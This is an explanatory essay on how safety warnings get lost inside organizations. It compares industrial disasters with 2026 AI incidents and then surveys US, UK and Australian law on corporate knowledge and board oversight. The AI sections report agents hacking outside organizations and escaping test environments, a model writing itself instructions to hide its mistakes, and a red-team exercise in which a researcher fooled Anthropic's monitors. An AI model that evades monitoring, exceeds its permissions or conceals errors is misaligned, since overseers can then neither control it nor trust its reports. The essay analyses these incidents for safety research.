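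But Anthropic asked a narrow question, since Claude was comparing a draft with what people at the company had already written down. Somebody must have known about the redacted incident to redact it. Dangers that nobody had recognized would be harder to find. A search of messages and documents also misses whatever people only said aloud.

Mythos 5 was also an awkward choice of reviewer, since the report was about its own alignment and it was the model whose biased reasoning had worried Anthropic most. Its criticisms are more useful than its praise, because a person with the same access can check a criticism against the documents, while accepting its verdict of "largely faithful" requires trusting that it looked in the right places.

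### What METR could see

The Risk Report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in February. Part of the argument was that Anthropic would notice serious misbehavior in its logs. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company hadn't noticed its models hacking real organizations until OpenAI's troubles prompted it to look.

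METR reached a similar view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which drew on the company's internal version of the report. That version contained examples of past worrying behavior and of how the monitors had responded. The journalist 春夏冬 (2026) summarizes the result in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and the unpublished examples led it to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It urged Anthropic to publish four of the redacted items and to test the whole monitoring system by attacking it.

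The reviewers describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal report, so they couldn't read the underlying transcripts. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage but did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change.

Earlier in the year, a METR researcher had spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the monitors more directly. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says the researcher, playing a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models, whose reasoning is easier to watch, to do the same.

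Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for its review of another part of the Risk Report, on AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The subject was different, so greater access may not explain the sharper disagreement. Still, a reviewer who sees only the finished report depends on the developer to have noticed the problem first, as the later tiers of NASA's flight reviews depended on the earlier ones.

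### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with access like an employee's. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff members company hardware, workspace and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, details of how its models are built, but it encourages employees to talk to the evaluators as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk.

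Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers, which 春夏冬 sets out:

| Tier | What evaluators see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic selects for a narrow study | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More than in tier 1 | Their findings, without approval; Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information, and they can say whether it was right to |
| 3 (METR) | Roughly what employees see, including training and safeguards in operation | Much the same as in tier 2 |

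Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything because some safety information would help attackers or competitors, but that an outsider can study the evidence in private and publish conclusions. It compares this arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks because a bank knows more about its own risks than outsiders do.

The comparison is weak because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank can't tell its examiners to leave. Gyges (2026) had already made this criticism in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, and also argues that METR is too small and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges suggests that an accountant with ties like these would probably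 have to decline the audit.

The October terms address some of this. Anthropic gave up its veto, and METR can tell the public what access it had. But Anthropic still makes the final decision on which information falls into the categories it can remove, and the arrangement remains voluntary.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, raises a different worry in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thinks outside evaluators are valuable, but that the science of these risks is too immature for anyone to "verify" or "audit" much. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't debate it and develop better standards. METR's October review illustrates her point. Readers learned that the monitoring was weaker than it looked, but the examples that had persuaded METR were still redacted.

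To catch failures like those of 2026, a reviewer needs access more than independence. Even a fully independent reviewer who had seen only Anthropic's reports in June would have found no break-ins. METR's team of six can't read hundreds of millions of transcripts, so much depends on whether it can choose its own questions and run its own searches. The team will also be on site when an employee has a concern that managers don't want to hear.

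## Where the warnings stopped: the cases compared

In the table, "how long" is the time from the day someone first had the warning until the harm occurred or, at GM and Anthropic, until the company acted. The Boeing row covers only the slow response in the simulator.

| Case | Who held the warning | Where it stopped | How long | What the decision-maker believed | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
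| Challenger | Thiokol's engineers | Managers at Thiokol, then Marshall | One night; the evidence about cold, a year | Marshall: Thiokol had settled it. Aldrich: nobody had objected | Rejected, then stranded |
| Columbia | Engineers studying the foam strike | Ham and the managers she asked | 15 days | Damage meant repairs after landing | Stranded, partly rejected |
| Boeing 737 MAX | An engineer, test pilots and at least four FAA representatives | Boeing's requirements sheets | Almost six years | Pilots would respond in time | Stranded |
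| GM ignition switch | Several departments; from February 2007, one report in the legal files | Between departments, then in committees | Almost seven years from that report | Stalls were a nuisance | Scattered, then stranded, then in effect rejected |
| GPT-4o update | Some hands-on testers | The launch decision | Not disclosed | Users liked the new version | Rejected |
| Tumbler Ridge | Some of about a dozen OpenAI staff | Whoever decided not to call the police | Eight months | No threat was credible and imminent | Rejected |
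| Hugging Face | One team in May, on-call staff in June | Below the leaders of incident response | Six weeks | A repaired server had solved the problem | Stranded, perhaps also rejected |
| Anthropic | Nobody; stored transcripts held the evidence | Storage | Three months; seven for the January break-in | The tests had no internet access | Closest to no warning held |

Only the Boeing result is a clear case of a warning that never reached anyone with authority to act. In most of the other cases, someone with that authority received at least part of the warning and decided not to act. Better reporting lines alone would therefore have prevented fewer of these failures than the term "structural secrecy" suggests.

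A warning can also stop with the manager who rejects it, because someone who has decided that a danger is acceptable has little reason to mention it to anyone else. Mulloy and Reinartz considered the O-ring dispute closed, so Aldrich never heard about it. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI after the on-call staff let the June test continue. Requiring managers to report every serious warning they override, with their reasons, would address this directly.

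Hardly any of the decision-makers thought they were taking a serious risk. They had classified the problem as something they already knew how to deal with, such as damage to repair after landing or the hacking expected in a hacking test.

The Hugging Face row is the least settled. In September 2026 The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. According to an excerpt reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), the executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. If this account is accurate, the executives rejected a general warning about monitoring, whether or not they knew about the message board.

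Anthropic's case fits the scheme badly because the scheme assumes that a person holds the warning. A case classed as "no warning held" would normally need more testing, but Anthropic had already run the tests and only needed to read the results.

### Two papers on AI developers

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that structural secrecy already operates at the leading AI companies. They treat it as one of four mechanisms behind the Challenger accident, the 737 MAX crashes and the 1979 meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The others are pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, and weakened independent oversight.

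Their evidence for structural secrecy at AI developers is thin. They reason that safety teams, product teams and leaders have different incentives and information, so researchers' concerns "may not reach or influence deployment decisions". As evidence, they cite published reports of safety researchers who resigned and said their employers put products first. They add that people who test models for weaknesses may record what they find without the authority to change the outcome.

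But a researcher who quits because leaders chose products over safety often believes the leaders heard the concern. Such resignations are better evidence that leaders rejected warnings than that warnings never reached them, and the phrase "reach or influence" covers both cases. People who quit in public are also an unusual group, since employees who raise a worry and see it fixed rarely announce it.

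Showing structural secrecy requires tracing a particular warning through a company and establishing that the decision-maker never saw it or didn't understand what it meant. OpenAI's admission about its incident leaders is evidence of this kind. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of the break-in for the agents' escape, but not for the admission.

They write that they have no conclusive proof, and that the resignations and the repeated rewriting of safety policies would also fit companies that were learning. They suggest comparing successive versions of each company's policies with the dates of outside events. Changes should follow new safety findings if the company is learning, and competitors' moves if its standards are slipping. Anyone could do this with published documents, though it would detect slipping standards rather than lost information.

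Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, claim less. The two Georgetown University researchers coded 18 incidents in which AI agents departed from rules, and compared them with 11 families of theory, most of them from criminology. They grade their conclusions at three levels:

- structural correspondence: the events have the shape that the theory describes
- explanatory plausibility: the theory accounts for the events at least as well as its rivals do
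- causal support: there is evidence that separates the theory from its rivals

They claim only structural correspondence for the ideas about organizations, including Turner's and Vaughan's. For instance, they see one of Turner's incubation periods at OpenAI in the seven weeks between 12 May, when an agent left the first message on the package server, and the outage of 4 July. They treat normalization of deviance as an untested hypothesis, because one episode per organization can't show that people repeatedly accepted a departure.

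That caution is right, because two decisions by OpenAI to continue testing, made ten days apart, don't establish a habit. NASA accepted O-ring damage over four years of flights.

### What is different about AI developers

One difference is speed. The disasters Turner studied built up over years, but a safety committee that met monthly would have met once or twice during OpenAI's seven weeks.

The cases also differ in the amount of evidence. NASA had about two dozen flights to compare, while OpenAI said in September that reviewing its "petabytes of agent activity logs" would take months. By early October the company had alerted more than 100 outside organizations to misbehavior by its agents, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026).

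Searches of such records can miss a lot. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that Hugging Face's first automated scan found only a quarter of the secrets that a later method recovered. At OpenAI, a monitor that covered 20% of samples took six weeks to detect a model writing itself instructions to conceal mistakes. Transluce, an independent laboratory, used public records to show that agents had probed data providers in March, two months before the earliest previously known activity.

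It is also harder to say what counts as a failure in an AI model. Engineers could inspect an O-ring and measure the erosion, as Barkett and colleagues point out, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behavior is an anomaly. NASA's categories were misleading, but NASA at least had a process for debating them.

The leading AI developers are also young, none much more than a decade old, while Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737. Vaughan found that NASA managers followed detailed rules, but at a young company a warning may stop because nobody has yet written a rule for where to send it.

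Youth and smaller size may help in other ways, since there are fewer layers to cross and people hear more of what their colleagues are doing. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on Redwood Research's blog, Buck guesses that a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive. That estimate is for useful information in general, so the employee might still not see a particular warning.

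The industrial cases are also better documented, because official investigators collected internal records and testimony. Most of what is known about the AI cases comes from the companies, which choose what to disclose and when. Axios reported that it was only in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that Meta and Anthropic said their models had hacked real systems during testing.

Employees are another possible source of information, but talking to outsiders is risky for them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety group. OpenAI said they had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. It hasn't identified the group, and exactly what the researchers shared isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it was a warning.

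Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, reply that they acted within the company's norms, and that policies for the Hugging Face investigation were being "developed in real time". They say former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the firings, employees will probably talk less if they don't know which conversations are allowed.

### Were the warnings clear only in hindsight?

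The historian Roberta Wohlstetter made the classic case for this objection in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She argued that American officials had many signals of the coming Japanese attack, but that the signals were mixed with noise, meaning irrelevant or misleading information. The signals were easy to pick out after the attack because everyone knew what to look for.

This is a good defense of some of the people in these cases. If the GPT-4o update had gone well, nobody would remember that a few testers thought it felt slightly off. The defense is weaker where people asked for something specific before the outcome was known. Thiokol's engineers asked for a delay, the engineers studying Columbia's wing asked for photographs, and some of OpenAI's staff wanted to call the police.

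Specific requests can also turn out to be noise, so the decision depends on how likely a warning has to be before it is worth acting on. Suppose that acting costs *C* and, if the warning is true, prevents a loss of *L*. If the probability that the warning is true is *p*, acting pays on average when

*p* > *C* / *L*

When the loss is 200 times the cost of checking, a check is worthwhile if the warning has more than a half-percent chance of being true. If one warning in 100 is true, checking every warning saves twice what it costs, although 99 of the checks find nothing. By this standard, photographing Columbia's wing was an easy decision even though a rescue might have failed, and so was pausing OpenAI's test in June. Reporting a ChatGPT user to the police was harder because a false alarm would do more harm.

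Some organizations, which researchers call high-reliability organizations, work roughly this way. They run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study how such organizations are managed, found that they treat small anomalies as symptoms of a larger problem and resist simple explanations. Their staff investigate a signal before anyone knows whether it matters, so they don't need to have predicted the accident.

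### Cases chosen because they failed

All eight cases are in the table because something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often silos do harm. If nine in ten large organizations have silos, about nine in ten disasters will happen in organizations with silos even if the silos are harmless. Barkett and colleagues concede that their own cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end in failure.

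Lemieux and Abouzeid have the same problem, since they could study only incidents that someone had noticed and disclosed. Only one report in their collection allows a rate to be calculated. It came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and found unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs. That rate measures how often agents misbehaved, but there is no comparable figure for how often warnings get lost inside companies.

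In their research on high-reliability organizations, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied US nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. These operations had very good safety records even though they were complex and hierarchical, with many specialized units that depended on one another. So the features that Vaughan holds responsible for structural secrecy don't lead to disaster by themselves. How people report problems and who can act on them must also matter.

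This research has its own selection problem, because an organization chosen for its good record may have been lucky. Comparing good and bad outcomes within one organization would be more informative, and near misses make that possible. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organizations using AI set up easy ways to report near misses, protect the people who escalate them, and use the reports to revise their evaluations. A company could then list every serious warning its staff raised in a year, note which ones reached someone able to stop the work, and compare what happened next. If outcomes were no better when warnings reached such a person, silos would be a smaller problem than these cases suggest.

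### What silos are for

Organizations also build silos on purpose. OpenAI tightened its security after allegations that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had taken knowledge from its models. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI uses a system called "tenting", which limits information about a project to people cleared to work on it. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only cleared employees could discuss it in shared office space. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* quotes one person who told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing." OpenAI has since refined the system. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reported that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

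Espionage is a real threat, and a company would be easier to steal from if every employee could see everything. Silos also let specialists concentrate and spare people the volume of reports that buried useful information at NASA. OpenAI attributed its missed warnings in 2026 to behavior that fit no familiar category, not to tenting.

A company can usually share a warning without sharing the secret behind it. OpenAI's security leaders could have learned that agents were reaching the internet without learning how the agents were trained. High-reliability organizations keep their specialists and their hierarchy, but in a crisis they let whoever best understands the problem decide, regardless of rank. They also spread responsibility for safety widely while making clear who is accountable for each decision, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI.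 It cautions that a company can't install a safety culture as if it were a component.

Warning people without revealing a secret is harder when the secret is itself the hazard. Korbak and colleagues say that AI models are becoming harder to monitor, and they want companies to agree not to develop designs that make this worse. An employee can't explain the danger of such a design without revealing something about it. One solution is to clear a few safety specialists for every project and give them authority to stop the work. That would protect the secret, but everyone else would depend on what those few people noticed and considered serious.

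## How courts decide what a company knew: the Bank of New England case and after

Silos can also protect a company in court. Fraud and many other offenses require knowledge or intent, and a company can argue that it had neither because no single employee knew enough. American judges disagree about whether to accept this defense. The Bank of New England, in Massachusetts, tried it in the 1980s and lost.

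### Thirty-one withdrawals

US banks had to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 within 15 days. A willful failure to report was a felony if it was part of a pattern involving more than $100,000 in a year. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), Judge Bownes described how the bank came to commit this felony 31 times.

On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough withdrew cash from corporate accounts at the bank's Prudential branch by handing a teller two to four checks at once. Each check was for less than $10,000, but he always received a single sum of more than $10,000. The bank recorded the checks separately and reported none of the withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

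Carol Orlandella and Patricia Murphy, the branch's head tellers, knew how McDonough made his withdrawals and shared responsibility for filing the reports. A bank auditor had discussed with them the rule that several transactions in one day could add up to a reportable amount. A project coordinator had sent the same rule to every branch manager and head teller in May 1983. Simona Wong, a former teller, testified that she had learned from Murphy that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable, and that Murphy once chose not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer." Other employees guessed that he was a bookmaker and suspected him of splitting his checks to avoid the reports.

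Prosecutors charged the bank, McDonough and both head tellers. All three people were acquitted, and the jury convicted only the bank. It faced a maximum fine of $500,000 for each felony, or $15.5 million in total, but the actual fine was far lower.

### The sum of what employees know

The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew about the reporting rule if any single employee knew it, or if the combined knowledge of all its employees covered it. If employee A knew one part of the rule, B another and C a third, she said, "the bank knows them all."

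The bank objected that this invited the jury to convict it merely for having poor internal communications. The First Circuit appeals court upheld the instruction. Bownes reasoned that a corporation acts only through its employees, so it knows what they learn at work. Bownes also reasoned that when large companies divide an operation into small parts, they divide the knowledge of it too. Following a 1974 case, he held that a company can't plead innocence on the grounds that no single employee had all the information and could understand what it meant. He considered the instruction "not only proper but necessary" for a company as compartmentalized as the bank.

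To convict the bank, the jury had to find that it had acted willfully as well as knowingly, either because an employee willfully failed to file a report or because the bank showed "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. The judge told jurors to consider how the bank had trained its staff, checked on them and responded to warnings.

The evidence of indifference was strong. On 7 August 1984, investigators told the branch manager and head teller that the bank had to report McDonough's withdrawals. It still had about a week to report the latest one on time, but it filed nothing for another nine months. In an internal memo, the bank concluded that whoever managed the branch "would have to have known that something strange was going on."

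Adding up the employees' knowledge may therefore have made no difference. If Wong was right, Murphy knew about the withdrawals, knew the rule and decided not to file, and the court could have attributed all of that to the bank without counting what anyone else knew. But Murphy's acquittal makes the verdict hard to interpret. The jury may have relied on the indifference of the bank as a whole, or on the conduct of an employee it wasn't willing to convict personally. Either way, the bank looked guilty of more than failing to combine what its employees knew, so the ruling is weak support for convicting a company whose employees were all innocent.

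### What one employee knows

The judge's first method, attributing one employee's knowledge to the employer, is the ordinary rule for anything learned on the job. It is enough for most warnings that stall inside an organization. Boeing's engineers, for example, knew about the test pilot's ten-second response, so a court wouldn't need to combine what different employees knew to find that Boeing knew. Courts need the idea of collective knowledge only when the information was scattered among several employees.

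Imputation has limits, and Judge Posner (2008) explained several of them with examples in *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc*. An employer isn't responsible for what an employee does on "a frolic of his own", a phrase from an English case of 1834. An employer is responsible for a deliberate wrong only if the employee was trying to serve the employer's goals. Suppose an employee embezzles tens of millions of dollars and hides the theft, so that the company unknowingly exaggerates its assets to investors. The company isn't guilty of fraud, even if the embezzler knew that investors would be misled, because he was stealing from the company rather than acting for it.

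Courts consider the knowledge of even fewer people when a company is accused of lying to investors. Posner followed a 2004 ruling under which courts consider what was known by the people who made or approved the statement, or supplied information for it, rather than by everyone at the company. The GM bankruptcy concerned who should have received a letter, and there Gerber asked instead whether enough people knew.

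### A lie that nobody told

Posner's case concerned Tellabs, which made equipment for fiber optic networks. Investors alleged that it had misled them about its two most important products. In December 2000 it announced that its new switching system was "available now", but shipped none in the next six months. It also said that its older system was "still going strong". According to the investors, Tellabs was meanwhile sending customers tens of millions of dollars' worth of the older system that they hadn't ordered, and renting extra storage space for the returns. Its largest customer had cut its orders in half.

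Posner first explained why a court shouldn't simply add up what employees know. If a clerk accidentally overstates the company's earnings and the chief executive repeats the figure in good faith, the clerk has made a mistake and the executive is at worst careless. Treating their actions together as fraud would attribute to the company "a state of mind that none of its employees had."

He still let the investors' suit continue. He found it very hard to believe that nobody in senior management knew the truth about the company's main products, and he didn't require the investors to name the person who did. If General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none, he wrote, a court could infer that some of the officials who approved the announcement knew it was false.

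This inference works well for facts that senior managers could hardly miss, such as an unsold flagship product, but badly for facts that tend to stay inside silos. A senior manager at Boeing could easily have missed one line about a pilot reacting slowly in an internal requirements sheet.

### The $78 that survived

Two years later another appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, rejected collective knowledge as proof of fraud against the government. Science Applications International Corporation, or SAIC, was advising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive materials. It had promised to avoid conflicts of interest and disclose any that arose. At the same time, it worked for two companies involved in recycling such materials from a government site in Tennessee. One of its vice presidents sat on the board of a trade association that lobbied for national recycling standards.

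The government sued SAIC under the False Claims Act, which imposes triple damages on contractors who knowingly submit false claims for payment. The trial judge told jurors they could find that SAIC had acted knowingly if the combined knowledge of all its employees gave "a reasonably complete picture" of the false claims. The jury found against SAIC, and the court ordered it to pay about $6.5 million.

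Judge Tatel (2010), in *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation*, explained that the instruction wrongly let jurors find fraud even if no individual knew about both the government contract and the conflicting work, and even if SAIC had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. A failure of communication could then count as fraud. The court threw out the fraud verdict, ordered a new trial, and left in place only the jury's $78 award for breach of contract.

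Tatel gave two reasons for not following the bank case. One was that the bank's guilt had still depended on the wrongful intent of particular employees. That reading is doubtful, because the trial judge had also let the jury convict the bank for its flagrant indifference as an institution.

His better reason was that Congress had already dealt with compartments when it defined "knowingly" in the False Claims Act to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. Congress was worried about executives who insulate themselves from what their subordinates are doing, which a Senate committee called "ostrich-like" conduct. If a contractor's structure kept it from learning that its claims were false, the government can use that structure as evidence of recklessness or deliberate ignorance. But the government still has to prove one or the other, and recklessness here means something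 worse than ordinary gross negligence.

The two courts agree more than their conclusions suggest, since both would punish a company that arranged its work with flagrant disregard for what it needed to know. They disagree about a company that is merely careless. Under the D.C. Circuit's rule, a contractor with mediocre internal communications may be liable for breach of contract, but it hasn't committed fraud.

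As in the bank case, the jury might not have needed to combine what different employees knew. Some SAIC employees knew about both the promise to avoid conflicts and the other work, and jurors could have found fraud from those employees' knowledge alone. The appeals court ordered a new trial because it couldn't be confident that the jurors had done so.

### Britain looks for a senior manager

British courts traditionally attributed an employee's guilty knowledge to the company only if the employee was its "directing mind and will". The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, traces this test to a 1972 case against the supermarket chain Tesco. In a 2018 case against Barclays, a judge required the person to have full discretion to act independently of the board in the relevant area, so even a director might not qualify. The owner of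 a small firm usually passes this test, but the board of a large firm delegates so much, to so many people, that hardly anyone there does.

Parliament has since widened the rule twice. From December 2023, a company could be guilty of certain economic crimes if a senior manager committed them while acting within the scope of their authority. The Crime and Policing Act extended this to all offenses. CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* dates the Act to 29 April 2026, and the law firm Osborne Clarke says the change took effect on 29 June. Osborne Clarke advises that a person's real influence over decisions matters more than their job title.

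In Britain, a company can now be guilty of a senior manager's crime even when the company was the victim. Posner's embezzler would not have made his employer guilty of fraud, but a British executive who did the same might. McNeill's *Corporate crime and the senior manager test* reports that several commentators thought the law unfair because it does not require an intention to benefit the organization.

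The reform does little about scattered knowledge, because one senior manager must still commit the whole offense. If the offense requires knowledge and the warning never reached a senior manager, the new rule doesn't apply. The rule could even give a company a reason to keep its senior managers uninformed.

Britain's "failure to prevent" offenses partly avoid this problem. Under one, in force since September 2025, a large organization can be guilty if an employee or agent commits fraud for its benefit, whether or not anyone senior knew. It has a defense if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, so the court looks at how the company was run, but someone must still have committed the fraud. Cheong argues that English law lacks a stable framework for harm that comes from an organization's procedures and fragmented structure rather than from an individual.

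### Australia looks at how the company works

Australia's federal Criminal Code, enacted in 1995, lets prosecutors show that a company authorized or permitted an offense by proving that its culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance". They can rely on the company's habits instead of an executive's state of mind. Bant (2025) notes in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* that many other Australian statutes keep the conventional requirement that one officer, employee or agent had the guilty state of mind.

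Bant, a law professor in Western Australia, would go further. Under her theory of Systems Intentionality, a company's knowledge and intentions appear in its regular ways of working. She compares a company to a cook following a recipe. Anyone watching can tell that the cook means to bake a cake and knows the main steps, even if a helper beats the eggs. If the cook keeps producing pancakes and never changes the recipe, it becomes hard to believe that the pancakes are a mistake. Bant thinks courts should presume that a company knows the critical features of any system it uses, unless the company proves otherwise.

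The High Court of Australia took up this idea in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), a case about a college that offered vocational courses paid for with government loans. The college knew that people might end up enrolled without realizing it, or in courses that didn't suit them. According to the judgment, it removed safeguards against these risks from its enrollment process. The judges unanimously found this unconscionable, according to Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability*. Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* notes that they did so without evidence that the people in charge wanted students to be harmed.

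Justice Gordon reasoned that corporations think and act through systems. Cheong counts two of the other six judges as supporting this reasoning, though Bant calls their support only arguable. Justice Edelman developed his own version, in which the system must have been built with the authority of senior people. Bant objects that this would let executives plead ignorance of practices that everyone below them followed. She points to Australian casinos, where information barriers helped keep executives unaware of longstanding practices that made money laundering easier.

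The college's case didn't test the theory on a company where nobody senior knew, because the court also held an executive, who had been the college's acting chief executive for part of the period, personally liable for being knowingly involved. The theory is also better suited to a harmful routine, such as the college's enrollment process, which worked as its managers had designed it. It is harder to apply to a single lost fact, such as the pilot's slow result in Boeing's simulator. A court might say that Boeing knew it had no routine for passing such results to the FAA, but that is different from saying its managers knew about this one.

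### Should courts add it up?

Suppose one employee knows a product has a dangerous flaw, another tells customers it has none, and neither knows what the other knows. Under each rule, a court would treat their employer roughly as follows.

| Rule | Does the company have the guilty state of mind? |
|---|---|
| First Circuit, 1987 | It knows both facts, but a jury must also find willfulness or flagrant indifference |
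| Seventh Circuit on securities fraud, 2008 | No, unless someone responsible for the statement knew it was false or was reckless |
| D.C. Circuit on false claims, 2010 | No, unless the company was reckless or deliberately ignorant |
| UK senior manager rule, 2026 | No, unless one senior manager committed the whole offense |
| Australian Criminal Code | Perhaps, if the company's culture encouraged or tolerated the offense |
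| Australian systems approach | Perhaps, if the false assurance came from the company's normal way of working |

The best argument for adding up employees' knowledge is about incentives. Without this rule, two companies can hold the same information and only the one whose departments share it will be liable. A company profits from dividing up its work and controls who reports to whom, while its customers can do nothing about either. It seems fair to hold the company responsible when that arrangement fails.

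But adding up the facts that different employees knew doesn't show that anyone drew the conclusion those facts support. In the earlier example of three warning signs, convicting the organization of knowingly accepting a 56% chance of a hazard would punish it for a belief that nobody held. The bank's jury faced an easier problem, because anyone who knew the rule and saw the cash could tell that a report was due. In a technical case, working out what the facts mean may be the hardest part.

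Hindsight makes this worse, because a prosecutor who already knows about the accident can pick out the few facts that pointed to it. The D.C. Circuit, quoting another court, described the method as piecing together "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge". A company that feared being judged this way might also keep fewer records, which would make warnings harder to find.

These objections are strongest when the penalty is for fraud or another crime of intent. They matter less when a company only has to warn its customers or pay for harm it carelessly caused, because neither requires anyone to have had a guilty mind. For crimes of intent, the D.C. Circuit's approach is more defensible. It punishes a company for organizing its work in a bad enough way, without attributing to it a thought that none of its people had.

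That approach still gives companies some reason to keep information in silos, because a careless company escapes and a reckless one may look careless from outside. Much of the evidence about why a company failed to act on a warning is in its own files and its employees' memories. Bant's proposal to make the company prove that a failure was accidental would help in civil cases, but it would be harder to justify in a criminal trial, where the prosecution normally has to prove guilt.

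## What directors and regulators must be told

A company may escape a fraud charge if its employees each knew only part of the truth. But other rules require it to arrange in advance for warnings to reach its directors or a government office. A judge applying those rules can ask whether these arrangements existed, without first deciding what the company knew.

### Delaware's duty of oversight

Boeing, GM and Anthropic are all Delaware corporations, so Delaware's courts decide what duties their directors owe. Under a 1996 ruling known as *Caremark*, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them about the company's main risks, and must then pay attention to it. If they don't, shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf, though such suits rarely succeed.

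In 2015 a listeria outbreak traced to Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream company, killed three people. A shareholder lawsuit against its directors survived a motion to dismiss. According to the shareholders' allegations, as summarized in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), managers knew of five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014, but the board's minutes don't mention any. The directors heard in September 2014 that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. They first discussed the contamination in February 2015, two days after the company began recalling products.

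Blue Bell's directors argued that the company had safety manuals, that government inspectors visited regularly and that managers briefed the board on operations. Strine, Delaware's chief justice, found this insufficient because managers could follow routine regulations without telling the board anything, and managers at any company will mention operations at a board meeting. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made almost nothing but ice cream, yet the board had no committee for it, no regular discussion of it and no rule about what managers had to report. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed.

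But the duty is easy to satisfy. Strine stressed that the court was examining only whether the directors had tried to create a reporting system, not how well it worked. He cited a 2015 decision dismissing a suit against GM's directors over the ignition switch. GM had a system for reporting risks to its board, and the shareholders were arguing only that it should have had a better one. So GM, with its many committees, was safer from this kind of suit than Blue Bell, which had no food safety committee.

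### Boeing's directors

In September 2021, the Delaware Court of Chancery applied the Blue Bell ruling to the 737 MAX in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety and that the audit committee focused on financial risk. The board didn't discuss safety regularly. Managers had no standing instruction to report on it, and their occasional reports were mostly favorable. The board didn't hold a call about the Lion Air crash until more than three weeks afterward, and attendance was optional.

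Judge Morgan Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers but allowed those against the directors. For that ruling, according to the legal news site JD Supra, she accepted the allegations that the directors had failed "to establish a reporting system for airplane safety" and had then ignored a red flag. The directors settled for $237.5 million before any trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Insurers paid the money to Boeing, not to the families of the people who died.

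A safety committee might not have learned about the test pilot's ten-second response, since even the MAX program's managers said they hadn't. The committee would have been more useful after the first crash, when everyone knew there was a problem and directors could have asked why the aircraft was still flying with the old software.

### What OpenAI's board heard

OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. One of them, Helen Toner, explained her reasons on The TED AI Show in May 2024. She said the board had learned from Twitter about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. She also said that Altman hadn't told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety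 processes.

Keach Hagey reported two examples in The Wall Street Journal in 2025. In late 2022, Altman told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. At about the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. The directors learned of the test from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting where nobody had mentioned it.

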